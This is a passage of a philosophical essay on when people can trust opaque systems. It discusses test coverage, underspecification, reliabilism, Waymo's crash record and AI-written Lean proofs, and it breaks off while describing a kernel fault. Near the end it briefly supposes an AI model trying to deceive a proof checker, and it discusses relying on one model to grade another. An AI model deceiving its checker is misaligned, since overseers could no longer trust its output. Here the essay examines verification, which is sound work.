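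Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, consider the objection that people can simply run a program for a long time under normal conditions and count its failures. Engineers call this soak testing. They answer that soak testing reaches only a tiny fraction of the paths through a program, and that its statistics describe the behaviour people happened to observe, not the software itself.

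They are right that soak testing can't show where the faults are or that there are none. But a user who wants to know how often the program will fail doesn't need to know how errors are distributed over paths. A run without failures on randomly drawn uses gives a probable upper limit on the overall failure rate, including failures on paths the test never took. If faults on those paths caused failures more often than that, the test would probably have run into one.

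#### Faster machines and better methods

Symons and Horner reply to several proposals for testing the paths more quickly. A program that runs the tests automatically is itself software whose own paths need testing. Even if each test took only the time light takes to travel one metre, testing every path in the 1,000-line program would take about 10,000 lifetimes of the universe. Running tests in parallel helps in some cases, but it can't divide up a long climate simulation in which each step depends on the ones before.

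Model checking is more successful. Engineers describe the system as a finite set of states, and a program checks whether the system can reach a state that violates the specification. In 2014 Symons and Horner stressed that engineers can learn about the software this way only if it matches the description. By 2019 they acknowledged that model checkers had produced impressive results, including verifying hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states. In one case, model checking had found errors in a control system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes, and some of those errors would have made the buildings less safe.

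A circuit with 10^50 states has far more states than the 1,000-line program has paths. The engineers had a description of the circuit that let them reason about huge numbers of states together instead of visiting each one, much as the tester reasoned about every income above 10,000. So whether people can understand a system well enough to generalise from a few cases depends less on its size than on whether they have a description that groups the cases correctly.

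#### The reply from software engineering

Critics who draw on software engineering research have made a similar reply to the path argument. In their view, whether people can survey a program depends on how its developers built it, not on whether someone could trace every path. Good developers divide a large program into parts with clear boundaries, so that a reader can understand each part separately and rely on its description when reading the others. When a program is impossible to follow, its developers have usually patched it together in a hurry or built it on old code they no longer understood.

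Dividing a program into parts greatly reduces the number of paths to test. Suppose a programmer splits the 1,000-line program with 100 branches into 20 parts with five branches each. Each part has 32 paths, so there are 640 to test in all instead of 10^30. The tester must then check that each part receives only the inputs it was written for and affects the other parts only in the ways its description allows.

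Mistakes often occur at that last step. Researchers who studied the defect records of a large commercial system, covering six releases over 17 years, found that defects spanning several components needed more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. But 80 per cent of these multi-component defects were concentrated in 20 per cent of the components, so engineers who kept such records would know where to look. They could not have learned this by reading the code in advance, and the critics agree that people's knowledge of software comes largely from observing it.

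The reply shows that people could understand much ordinary software, but not that they do. Hinsen reports that almost no scientific software receives an in-depth independent review, and that detailed specifications are rare even outside science because they cost so much to write and maintain. A scientist who uses such a program may know as little about its inner workings as the hospital knows about its network. But somebody could have written the program so that others could read it, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a network that reads X-rays well and comes with a comparably readable description of how it works.

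### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks people are too quick to call systems inscrutable, including systems that learn from data. He argues that organisations always build or choose a system for some purpose, and at some point decide that it is fit for that purpose. They must have had reasons for these decisions, which others can ask about. If they applied a learning method to some data without thinking about what it should capture, he calls that malpractice rather than a sign that the technology is inscrutable.

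He distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. One is to learn what its designers wanted it to do, how they built it and which alternatives they rejected. For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed applicants tend to repay their loans. A proper review of the design would reject this model because clothes don't make a person creditworthy, and reviewers can see that without tracing the model's arithmetic. The other is to study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that supports bail decisions in the United States, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

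Kroll makes a strong case that organisations shouldn't use opacity as an excuse, but his argument helps less with untested cases. Understanding a system through its inputs and outputs is a form of testing, so it can't also justify extending the test results to new cases. The hospital can learn from design documents where the training images came from and which patients the developers had in mind, but not whether the network reads a slightly darker image in the same way. Kroll accepts that people generally find learned systems hard to understand as mechanisms, and that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover how a system works.

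His more useful suggestion may be that this understanding is often unnecessary. He observes, in effect, that people don't know how a doctor's brain reaches a diagnosis and manage by validating the results carefully. Someone who takes this view can accept that the network is opaque but deny that justified confidence in it requires understanding it.

### Coverage without understanding

A neural network lacks the tax calculator's advantages because its code only multiplies and adds, and whether it gets an image right depends on the weights. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced the measure called neuron coverage, and its later journal version both reported how much of the code a test input exercised. For most of the networks tried, one randomly chosen input ran every line, so by the standards of ordinary software a single test had covered the whole program.

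The network does have a rough equivalent of branches. In many networks, the function φ replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron either passes a value on or outputs zero. A network with 100 such neurons has up to 2^100 patterns of active and inactive neurons, the same as the number of paths in the 1,000-line program, and useful networks have thousands of neurons or more. As long as the pattern stays the same, the values that reach the output layer are fixed weighted sums of the pixels, just as the tax in one branch is a fixed multiple of the income plus a constant. But a tester couldn't finish the argument that worked for the calculator, because there is no formula for pneumonia to compare the sums with. The tester could know exactly what the network computes for one pattern and still not know whether the answer is right for every image that produces that pattern.

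*DeepXplore* proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines of code. The input that ran every line activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. All 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits together activated only 58 to 84 per cent, depending on the network. The researchers reasoned that the inactive neurons might hide mistakes, as untested lines can in ordinary software. If a network has never been given a picture of a face with a red nose, for instance, nobody knows whether it might mistake a clown for a red car.

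They then wrote a program to look for such mistakes. It changes an ordinary image step by step, searching for changes that activate new neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. The program found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left in one image but turned right into a guardrail in a slightly darker version. The network had passed the test on the original image, but that result did not carry over to a nearly identical one.

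These errors were real, but later studies cast doubt on whether they were found because of coverage. Other researchers had made the measure finer, for example by dividing each neuron's range of values into sections and counting how many sections the tests reached. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the result stated in its title. In another study from this period, researchers changed a standard method of producing misleading images so that it also raised neuron coverage. The changed method produced fewer images that fooled the network.

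Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended an earlier critical study with nine networks and four sets of images. They retrained networks either on test images that had raised coverage or on test images that had not, and found no significant difference in quality. Quality didn't rise steadily with coverage either. A search guided by coverage found fewer failures than one that changed pixels in whatever direction most increased the network's error.

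Yang and colleagues found something else that matters to anyone who repairs a network and tests it again. Retraining on the failures from one search method didn't repair the failures from the other. One possible explanation was that the coverage-guided search could also rotate and blur images, while its rival could only adjust pixels. They limited both methods to adjusting pixels, and the repairs still didn't carry over. When a programmer corrects the tax calculator's condition, every income below 10,000 comes out right. When developers retrain a network on a set of failures, they can't assume that they have removed a common cause. (Most of the quality measures in this study concern images altered to mislead a network, so the results say less about its accuracy on ordinary ones.)

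*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the comparison with code coverage and adds measures for whole layers. Even with finer counting, the comparison has a weakness, because running a line of the tax calculator shows a tester what that line does to other numbers, while activating a neuron once shows only that it can be active. The network's answer depends on which other neurons are active with it. A few hundred images might activate every neuron in a network at least once and still produce only a few hundred of the possible patterns of active neurons.

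### Equal scores and different networks

Even an excellent test score does not show which rule a network has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. If the only requirement is that x + y = 10, then x and y could be 3 and 7, or 9 and 1. Similarly, nothing in an underspecified training procedure favors one of these networks over another, so it returns one more or less arbitrarily.

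Underspecification differs from the problem of the X-ray networks that relied on doctors' annotations. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Any network trained to get the best possible score on such data would learn to use the marks, so every copy would have the same defect. With underspecification, the data may contain everything a network needs to learn the right rule, but only some of the copies with the same score will learn it.

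To detect this, the researchers trained the same kind of network several times on the same data, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training). They confirmed that the networks scored nearly equally on held-out data, then gave them **stress tests**, which check a particular behaviour that matters in use. The stress test results varied from one network to another. If all the networks had done worse by the same amount, the likely cause would have been a mismatch between the training data and the new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

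They used several kinds of stress test, all of which the physicist could try at the hospital. She could calculate the error rate separately for images from the main machine and the bedside one. She could test the network on new images from another hospital. Or she could change an image in a way that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as making it slightly darker, and see whether the answer changes. Each test requires her to think of the relevant difference first, so a network that passes them all may still differ from its siblings in some way she hasn't thought of.

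The estimate from a random sample is still valid, and D'Amour and colleagues accept it as a kind of guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. The problem arises when someone applies the result to other kinds of data. Suppose the supplier retrains the network with a new seed and gets the same score on the same test images. The new version might still handle bedside images much worse than the old one if the test set contains none. For the same reason, the supplier's record with earlier networks is weaker evidence than it would be for products that are alike in every respect that affects their use.

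Later work suggested that the problem is more general. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes sets of networks trained to perform about equally well on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. It treats the number of such networks the researchers could produce as a measure of how far a task is from having a single solution, and concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It also warns against relying on a good result on unfamiliar data, because a network may do well there by accident and fail on the next unfamiliar set.

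Somebody has to use knowledge of the task to settle what the data leave open. *Predicting is not Understanding* gives the example of adding rotated copies of the training images. This helps a network that identifies flowers, because rotating a flower doesn't change what kind it is, but it may harm one that reads traffic signs. The choice draws on people's understanding of flowers and signs, not of the network. That understanding can still give them a reason to expect similar behaviour on certain untested images, but they then have to test whether the network learned what the rotated copies were meant to teach.

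### Right once and right every time

These studies used much weaker systems than those available now, so the best models may no longer have the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a relevant test of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

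Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 language models. On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. With several attempts, each of the five could give a right answer in every family of question variants. When the researchers required a model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86 per cent, with scores from 81 to 92. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

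Part of the fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors occur at random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. If it had instead always failed on the same few families and always succeeded on the rest, its score would have barely fallen under the stricter rule. But in about one family in seven, on average, the best models gave both right and wrong answers to what a person would consider the same easy question. Homogeneity fails for those families, so a correct answer to one version doesn't show that the model will answer the others correctly.

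With people, success on hard problems is usually good evidence of competence on easy ones. A mathematician who can prove a difficult theorem can be trusted to count coffee mugs. Kelly and colleagues point out that current models have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, but can still fail at tasks like counting mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Testers who judge the similarity of tasks by how people would handle them may therefore group the wrong cases together.

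When the researchers wrote the exam's original questions in May and June 2026, they kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes the exam closer to debug testing than to a random sample of what people ask, so its scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, and they probably make the models look less reliable than their users find them. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that leading models had improved significantly on the exam over the previous six months, and invites the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

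A company that plans to have a model read thousands of delivery labels a day can't use the exam to determine the model's error rate on those labels. It would need to test the model on a random sample of its own labels, with several attempts at each if the model will see the same label more than once.

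## Reliability without understanding

A company can test a model on a random sample of its labels and learn how often the model misreads them without learning how it reads them. Reliabilists think the company may not need to know how, because they hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Most people can't explain how their eyesight works, but they are justified in believing that there is a chair in front of them when they see one. If reliabilists are right, the argument from opacity fails because its premise that only understanding can supply reasons for confidence is false.

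### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, applies this view to algorithms, including learned ones. Durán contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output.

Durán attributes one definition of justification to people who think it requires transparency. Under this definition, someone must have shown, directly or indirectly, the path the algorithm took to the output, and the person who believes the output must have reasons to think the algorithm took that path. Under Durán's own definition, **computational reliabilism**, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its developers specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what he calls reliability indicators.

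Taken literally, "most of the time" is a low standard, since a network that misread four X-rays in ten would meet it. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. A clean record is evidence of that tendency, but a network could have one without being reliable.

He sorts the indicators into three types:

- **Technical performance** covers accuracy, error rates, checks against real data, and the past successes and failures of the methods used.
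- **Computer-based scientific practice** covers the expert knowledge and accepted theory that people have built into the algorithm.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers what happens when other people debate, test and try to replicate the results.

For the X-ray network, the 1,000 test images belong to the first type. A radiologist would contribute to the second by making sure that the labels reflect a sensible definition of pneumonia, and other hospitals would contribute to the third by trying the network themselves and arguing about the results.

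Durán's main example of why performance isn't enough is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that it ranks a random photograph from one group above a random one from the other. Durán reads the score more loosely, as being right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not just memorised the pictures. They then announced a law about the faces of non-criminals.

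Durán thinks the network's verdicts didn't justify believing that anyone was a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection with any established research on either. He thinks transparency wouldn't have helped, because pointing to the facial features that produced a verdict doesn't show that those features are a reason to believe it.

He is right about the network, but a reliabilist could reject it on simpler grounds. Four in ten of the photographs showed people who had been convicted or were wanted, far more than in any ordinary crowd. Suppose the network classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly, and someone uses it on 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 of the criminals and 495 other people, so only 16 per cent of those it flags will be criminals. The score measures how well the network sorts one collection of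 photographs, and nobody had shown that it would be reliable on anyone else. Background knowledge about crime is still valuable, because it gives people a reason to distrust the score before the network has flagged anybody.

Durán concedes that he hasn't said how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. A hospital therefore can't use his account to decide whether to rely on a network that has an excellent test record but little support from medical theory.

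### Instruments, experts and networks

Duede (2022), also a philosopher, agrees in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but doubts that the networks' track record justifies this reliance. He first sets aside cases in which someone can check a network's output independently, because he says opacity doesn't matter there.

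Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, which encouraged them to look for an exact relationship. They guessed one, found counterexamples, corrected the guess and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

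The hospital would be in the same position if a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis, but the network would save much less work. The hospital wants to act on answers that nobody has checked, and Duede worries about those cases.

Duede doesn't think past success settles these questions. The record of deep learning in general is little help, because nobody has a list of all the failed attempts, and failures elsewhere don't count against a particular network that works. A particular network's record on held-out data is better evidence, but networks with equal scores can behave differently in use. He adds that the real world often contains a great many strange events, each very rare, so even a test set with plenty of odd cases leaves most of them out.

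A large random sample still measures the overall error rate, rare failures included, but it may not measure the harm those errors do. If one misreading in a thousand does more damage than all the others together, a hospital could know the network's error rate but have little idea how much harm its misreadings do.

Duede next asks whether we could trust a network as we trust an instrument. Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device registers the resulting charge. People can rely on such a process without understanding it. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how their telescopes magnified, and alchemists used litmus to detect acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. According to Duede, they were justified because a steady physical process connected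 the instrument to the world, and they could find its limits by experiment. A network is a mathematical function, and no such process connects its answer to the patient's lungs.

Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that people designed from known principles. A scientist can trust a simulation without following each step because she knows which equations it solves and when its method works. She also knows the arithmetic a neural network performs, but not what principles, if any, its trained weights implement. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, likewise concludes that opacity does not in principle prevent us from learning from simulations, but may be a fundamental obstacle for machine learning.

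We also cannot trust a network the way we trust an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody can examine the proof. Even if there are reasons behind a network's answers, nobody can inspect them to judge whether they are good.

The contrast with telescopes seems exaggerated. Once training ends, a network gives the same answer to the same image every time, so it is as consistent as the mercury in a thermometer. The more important difference is how easily people can find the limits of each one's reliability. A thermometer responds to one quantity, and its maker can test it at every temperature from freezing to boiling. X-rays differ in countless ways, and nobody knows which of those differences affect the network's answer.

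Duede concludes that networks need a new category of justification and hopes that experiments on the networks themselves will supply it. Grote and colleagues reply that he doesn't explain what this category would be, apart from better tools for interpreting networks.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Drugs make a better comparison than telescopes, because patients also differ in countless ways. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out the main way it relieves pain until 1971. Doctors who prescribed it before then were surely justified.

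Researchers can test whether a drug works without knowing how it works, by comparing people who take it with people who don't. Most people with a headache recover whether or not they take anything, so a long list of patients who took a pill and felt better is little evidence that the pill works. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the drug and who gets a dummy pill, so that apart from the drug, the two groups differ only by chance. If many more people recover in the drug group, either the drug worked or the difference is a coincidence whose probability the researchers can calculate.

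Knowing the mechanism doesn't make a trial unnecessary either. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a program called BenevolentAI to search medical papers and drug data for existing drugs that might help. It suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. As Durán recounts, the researchers could name the proteins the drug blocks and explain why blocking them should keep the virus out of cells. Other doctors pointed out that the drug would also block signals the body uses to fight viruses, and might harm patients with weak immune systems. Both arguments rested on sound knowledge of the mechanism, but that knowledge could not show which effect would be larger in actual patients.

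The comparison favours reliabilism, but it has limits. Aspirin today is the same molecule that earlier patients took, whereas a supplier may change a network every month. Doctors also use what they know about the body to judge whether a trial's results are likely to hold for other patients, for instance whether results from adults apply to children. Grote and colleagues note that trials of clinical models raise methodological problems that drug trials don't. For example, a doctor who uses the network on some of her patients may learn from it and then treat the comparison group differently.

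### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis now provide a much larger record than any hospital could. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same places, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, while the driverless cars had about 183. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for the driverless cars. Three such crashes over that distance support the claim, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that the driverless cars' rate is below 0.029 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, about seven times that upper bound.

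| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

These are a company's figures about its own product, though the crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and anyone can download them. In an outside analysis, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, this left 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless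 miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 900,509 in about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 4.06 per million. The driverless rate was 68 per cent lower. The study still depended on Waymo for the number of miles.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes.

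The record shows that the driverless cars are safer than human drivers overall, but those drivers include people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. It doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober person who is paying attention. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo. It found that the driverless cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. Those models have better safety equipment than older cars, but the comparison can still include drunk or distracted drivers.

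Nobody can yet say much about deaths. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock called for, but it includes at least one death. In September 2025, as the Arizona Daily Star reported in *Data* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and even one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report on deaths separately. Instead, it offers a simulation that placed its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

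This is a strong case for reliabilism. Few people who ride in these cars or share the road with them know anything about the software. Yet their evidence that it is safer than the average driver is better than the evidence most people have about their own driving.

### Roads the record leaves out

The published comparison covers ordinary streets in five areas. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

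In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars handled flooded roads and closed freeway construction zones badly. On 20 April an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads the cars could slow down for standing water but not stop. Waymo restricted them in bad weather the same day and later recalled all 3,791. In June it recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, six of them in Phoenix. The Arizona Daily Star found no freeway construction incidents in the federal crash reports for Phoenix, presumably because driving into a closed road isn't a crash unless the car hits something.

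The recalls are consistent with the crash figures, because a car can be far safer than a person over millions of ordinary miles and still drive into a flood. When one person misjudges a flooded road, most other drivers will still stop, but every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so all 3,791 had the same defect. The fleet's millions of miles on dry roads provided no evidence about it.

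A reliabilist can answer that no process is reliable everywhere, and that we should trust this one only in the conditions where it has a record. Durán says as much about Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. He concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. (Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove the system wrong, since doctors in different countries may treat the same cancer differently.)

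But the limits of the local area may be unknown until something goes wrong. Waymo's engineers knew that snow was outside their record, but they seem to have learned about the construction zones from the incidents. The practical response is to monitor the system and restrict it as soon as it fails, as Waymo did. This works when the first failure involves an empty car in a flood, but much less well when the first failure kills someone.

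Conditions can also change because people act on the system's results. Durán describes a model that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct but reflected the different care doctors had given them. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores would remove the care that had made the predictions true. The model itself would not have changed, and its record until then would have been accurate.

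### Which process has the record?

Reliabilists have long faced the objection that any belief comes from many processes at once. A Waymo passenger who believes she will arrive safely is relying on tonight's software version, the company's software in general, its way of approving new versions, and driverless cars as a class. These may differ in reliability, and reliabilism gives no rule for choosing which of them counts. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. A broad class has plenty of data, but much of it is about other systems, and narrowing the class may leave almost none.

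Waymo's published totals combine all its software versions. The company reasonably says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions about each, and adds that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Still, combining versions can hide a bad update. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes for a week, there would be about five such crashes instead of two or three, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 per million miles to 0.68.

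By the rule of three, a new software version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. The whole fleet would take about three and a half weeks to drive that far. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year, even if none occurred. A company that updates its software more often than that will never have a long enough record for its current version to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

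To approve an update, Waymo therefore checks it against a set of requirements and sets out the argument for its safety in an assurance case. Waymo regards the subsequent crash record as confirmation that this procedure works, and so as grounds for expecting similar results from later versions and in new cities. This is a sensible answer to the reference-class problem, because it treats the crash record as evidence about the approval procedure. It would be more convincing if Waymo published the results for each version, since a procedure that usually approves good software may occasionally approve a bad version.

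Waymo's record in Atlanta shows how evidence builds up in a new city. By the end of March 2026, its cars had had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30 per cent chance of that result. Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. By June the cars had been in about 7 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 56, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain.

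For a sixth city that the cars have never entered, the only evidence is their record in the other five. If we treated the cities as random draws and started with no opinion about the success rate, five successes would imply a six in seven chance of success in the next city. But Waymo chooses its cities, and presumably starts with those that suit its cars. The estimate would be too low for another warm city with wide streets and might be far too high for Oslo. Teoh and colleagues are stricter, and say that their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied.

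Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman that would narrow the choice. Under this proposal, a process has to be reliable only across circumstances similar to the actual ones, as long as the range is wide enough to show that the right answer was no accident. This helps with thermometers, but for a network someone first has to say which circumstances are similar, and pictures that look almost the same to a person may not be similar for the network.

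### Who keeps the record

Grote and colleagues also raise a difficulty for computational reliabilism in particular. Two of its safeguards, a history of successful use and expert judgement, work only where a field has settled standards for success and expertise. Learned systems often unsettle those standards. Judges and lawyers disagree, for instance, about how much weight a court should give to a program's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. Computational reliabilism is meant to help people decide when to trust such a program, but it seems to require that they have already worked that out.

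Durán's 2025 account offers a partial reply. He counts debate among scientists as one of the things that make an algorithm reliable, and accepts that later indicators of reliability may replace the current ones. He says the argument over baricitinib helped establish how much evidence doctors should require and which patients the drug might harm. So a practice can become orderly while people are using the system. That is plausible for medicine, which had clinical trials and journals long before neural networks, but it is less helpful to a court that has no agreed way of finding out whether the program was right.

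Even in road traffic, which has a long history of crash statistics, the crash reports for driverless cars could not be used as they were. Companies had to report scrapes that no human driver would mention, and Teoh and colleagues judged only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they examined to be the kind that people report to the police. They had to sort the reports by hand, which they warn will not be feasible as the fleets grow. Waymo was the only company that published enough information about its mileage, so they could not calculate a crash rate for any of its competitors. The record that makes the cars a good example for reliabilism exists because one company chose to release its figures and outside researchers spent a long time cleaning up the data. Grote and colleagues' objection shows how much work must be done before anyone can judge a system reliable, though it does not refute reliabilism.

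### Reasons that someone can give

Two hypothetical hospitals use identical copies of a very accurate X-ray network. One has tested it on 1,000 random images, while the other bought it because the salesman was persuasive. On a simple reliabilist view, doctors at both hospitals are equally justified in believing the network's results, since the same reliable process produced their beliefs. But most people would say that the doctors at the second hospital were merely lucky that the network was accurate.

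Durán's indicators weaken this result but don't remove it. His definition requires that the developers built and maintained the network properly, but not that the doctor knows they did. Someone deciding whether to rely on a network can't act on its reliability unless she has some evidence of it. Reliabilism is more useful to her as an account of what that evidence has to show, namely that the process is reliable, even if it doesn't show how the process works.

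Duede would ask for more, because he holds that when people rely on an authority, somebody must eventually have direct reasons for the claim, as the mathematician has a proof. The first hospital's statistician has direct reasons for the claim that the network misreads fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the hospital's X-rays. She can tell anyone who asks how she drew the images, who labelled them and how many the network got wrong. But she has no direct reasons for the claim that a particular patient has pneumonia, and can offer only the error rate.

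For the patient, that rate is a good reason to believe the diagnosis, and may be a better one than an average radiologist's opinion. But she loses the chance to dispute it. A radiologist can point to a shadow on the lung, and a colleague can object that it is an old scar. The network's excellent record applies equally to its right answers and its few wrong ones, so she can't use it to tell them apart.

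## Checkers that are understood and checkers that are not

A patient can't dispute a diagnosis when the only support for it is an error rate. Some answers from opaque networks are easier to check. If a network factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying, even if nobody can explain how the network found the factors.

The argument from opacity concerns cases in which people understand neither the system nor the checker. Often they understand one of the two:

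| | Checker understood | Checker not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **System understood** | An accountant reads the tax calculator's code and compares its answers with the law | A language model writes the calculator's tests and nobody reads them |
| **System not understood** | A short program checks a proof that an AI model wrote | A language model grades another model's answers |

People who understand the system have some protection against a bad checker. Someone who knows how the tax calculator works, for example, would notice a test that expects a tax of minus 200. If people understand only the checker, their confidence in the system depends entirely on how much the checker can check.

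A radiologist who labels X-rays falls between the two categories, because nobody can trace her thinking but she can give reasons for her diagnosis.

### Proofs too long to read

Mathematics has the best examples of an opaque system with an understood checker. One is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two in a row always gives a transformation in the collection, and so does reversing one. Finite groups are built from finite simple groups, and the classification lists all of these. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

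Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The result has about 43.1 million lines, which would take a person more than 16 months to read at one line a second, day and night.

The rewriting exposed mistakes in the published articles. Most were small, such as typos or missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and took a different route. Here an opaque system with an understood checker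 gave better assurance than decades of expert reading.

The part of Lean that people have to trust is a small program called the kernel. Suppose a proof has established that 12 is even and that the square of every even number is even, and its next line states that the square of 12 is even. The kernel checks whether a permitted rule leads from the earlier lines to this one. If any line fails this check, the kernel rejects the proof. The check doesn't require knowing why the argument works or where it came from.

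This is why the opacity of the AI model doesn't matter. A sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false theorem, even from a model that guesses or tries to deceive. An accepted proof justifies confidence only in that theorem, so the kernel has to check the model's next proof too. Because the kernel checks each answer people want to rely on, nobody has to reason from tested cases to untested ones.

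### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel is software, so it can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted even though it was false. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

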